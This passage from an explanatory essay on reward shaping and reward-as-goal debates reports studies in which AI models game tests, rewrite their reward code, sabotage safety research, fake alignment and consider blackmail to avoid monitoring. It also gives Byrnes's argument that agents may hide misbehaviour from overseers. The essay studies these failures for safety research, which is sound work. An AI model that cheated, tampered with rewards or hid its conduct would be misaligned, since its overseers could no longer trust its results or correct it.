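On the 29 tasks, potential-based shaping was no better than the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of policy invariance rarely holds in practice. But slow learning does not contradict that guarantee, which covers only which policies are optimal. Lee and colleagues also used the hints directly as potentials, although the experts had written them as rewards for the agent to add up over time. Hints designed as potentials might have done better.

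The constraint only sets a minimum for the task reward. If the main policy keeps exceeding that minimum, α falls to zero and the agent trains on the plain sum of the task reward and the hint, so any incentive to exploit the hint remains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a related method for language models. The training program allows only one extra reward at a time. It regularly tests the model on questions kept out of training, and switches an extra reward on or retires it based only on that score. Like the two constraint methods, this one relies on measured task performance, so it would miss a bad habit that did not lower the score.

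### Does reward define a goal or strengthen habits?

What remains after a hint is withdrawn also depends on how reward changes an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that in methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it, and the agent comes to pursue whatever those computations steer it toward. He considers the usual textbook description, in which the agent tries to maximise reward, misleading for these methods.

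In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the AI's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it away. The AI may later work out that the button causes the reward, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects earns as much as one that wants reward. He also notes that proofs that an agent will learn the best policy depend on conditions that do not hold in the real world. One such condition is that the agent tries every action at least once, and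 a real agent that did so would quickly destroy itself.

Turner calls reward shaping the most prominent exception to the usual practice of treating reward as a statement of what the designer wants. A designer who rewards a chess program for captures is trying to build a skill. Marklund and colleagues see the same kind of reward as a distorted statement of the designer's goals, because it mixes what she wants with her beliefs about how to get it.

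Critics replied that Turner had overstated his case and that whether an agent seeks reward depends on the algorithm. An agent that plans by searching for actions with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. A language model has already learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still doubts that ordinary training will make reward a model's main aim.

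The two views make different predictions about a chess program whose reward for captures has faded to zero. If the program pursues reward, it should stop preferring captures once it learns that they earn nothing. If training has only strengthened habits, the program should stop making captures that lose games, but may still prefer captures in positions where they do not affect the result. A designer could test this by counting captures in such positions before the capture reward fades and long afterwards.

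If training stops when the hint is withdrawn, the agent cannot learn through training that anything has changed. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes what training optimises from what the trained agent pursues, and points out that only the agent's pursuit continues after training stops. An agent usually cannot observe a shaping reward directly, so nothing in its surroundings changes when the reward disappears. Under either notion of a goal, it will keep behaving as before unless it has some other way to find out that the hint has gone.

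### What models keep after learning to cheat

Experiments on language models show that behaviour rewarded in one task can spread to others. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a sequence of tasks that the models could game, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated the models' reward. The models rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, although they had never been trained to do so.

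A study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 found broader effects in environments like those used in Anthropic's production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt states that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to wider misconduct.

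Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using 103 programming problems. They gave the problems faulty tests that correct programs would fail, and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of a short training run, the models that had learned to cheat cheated in almost every attempt.

They then scored the models on ten measures of misconduct. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could invent evidence against a colleague to gain more influence. Models that had learned to cheat without inoculation prompts averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs, where higher scores are worse. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise in misconduct during training. Models trained with inoculation prompts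 also cheated, but their misconduct scores were about as low as those of models that never learned to cheat.

The reward function was the same with and without inoculation prompts, and the models cheated either way, but they behaved differently afterwards. This supports Turner's claim that a reward function does not by itself determine what an agent will pursue.

Inoculation prompting may not always work. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit on the models tested.

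Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than without the documents. A model's statements about its training are therefore a poor guide to the training's lasting effects.

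Sometimes a learned behaviour disappears when the prompt that encouraged it is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models worked on arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the program that checked their answers. When the training prompt included a sentence that led them to use this loophole, they cheated in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, the models almost never cheated. They had learned to cheat only when they saw the sentence. If a designer fades out a reward that the model cannot see, the behaviour has no such signal to depend on.

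The effects of early training can also fade. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, who tried to improve a model's values partway through training and found that the effects often did not last through later training.

The experiments on cheating all concern behaviour that developers did not want, and none tested what happens when a designer withdraws a harmless hint. Jose and Stastny think that models already associate reward hacking with misconduct, so learning one encourages the other. Partial credit for passing five tests out of ten has no such association, and these results give no reason to expect it to lead a model to blackmail anyone. But they do show that what a model learned for reward can affect its behaviour in situations where nobody is rewarding it.

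### Failures that designers do not notice

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that designers will keep fixing the failures they can see. If a boat circles for points, they can reward it for passing checkpoints or remove the targets, then train it again. He expects this to work for quite a while and to produce increasingly impressive and profitable agents. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee that its designers would correct it. The agent may then hide what it is doing, so that the designers see nothing to fix.

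Some readers doubted that designers could keep fixing failures for that long. One commenter argued that companies judge agents by tests and ratings, so training may produce research papers that look convincing but are wrong. If this problem keeps returning in new forms, it could hold back progress until researchers find a more general solution, which might also make agents safer.

Byrnes replied that people can wait to give the reward until they are sure the work has succeeded. For example, they could reward an agent for making money only after spending a year checking how it did so. The rewards would be sparser and come later, so this would work only for agents that can learn from such rewards. Byrnes expects those agents to exist before AI matches people in every area. The commenter objected that relying on human checks would give up much of the benefit of automation. Another objection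 was that fixes may work in every case designers test and then fail in more extreme ones, and that companies do not reliably learn from such failures.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that hide their aims, but designers can also miss an ordinary habit that an agent isn't hiding. Designing a reward by trial and error removes only the problems the designer notices, so a bad habit can survive after the hint is withdrawn if it doesn't reduce the task reward and nobody looks for it.

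Researchers could look for such habits by training several agents with different hints, withdrawing the hints, continuing training on the task reward, and comparing behaviour that the task reward does not measure. Jeon and colleagues' running robots showed such a difference in body height, depending on whether the height hint was a direct reward or a potential, but the hints were still active. If a consistent difference remained long after the designer had withdrawn both hints, the hints would probably be the cause. This comparison would not catch the agents that worry Byrnes most, because they might behave differently when they knew someone was checking.
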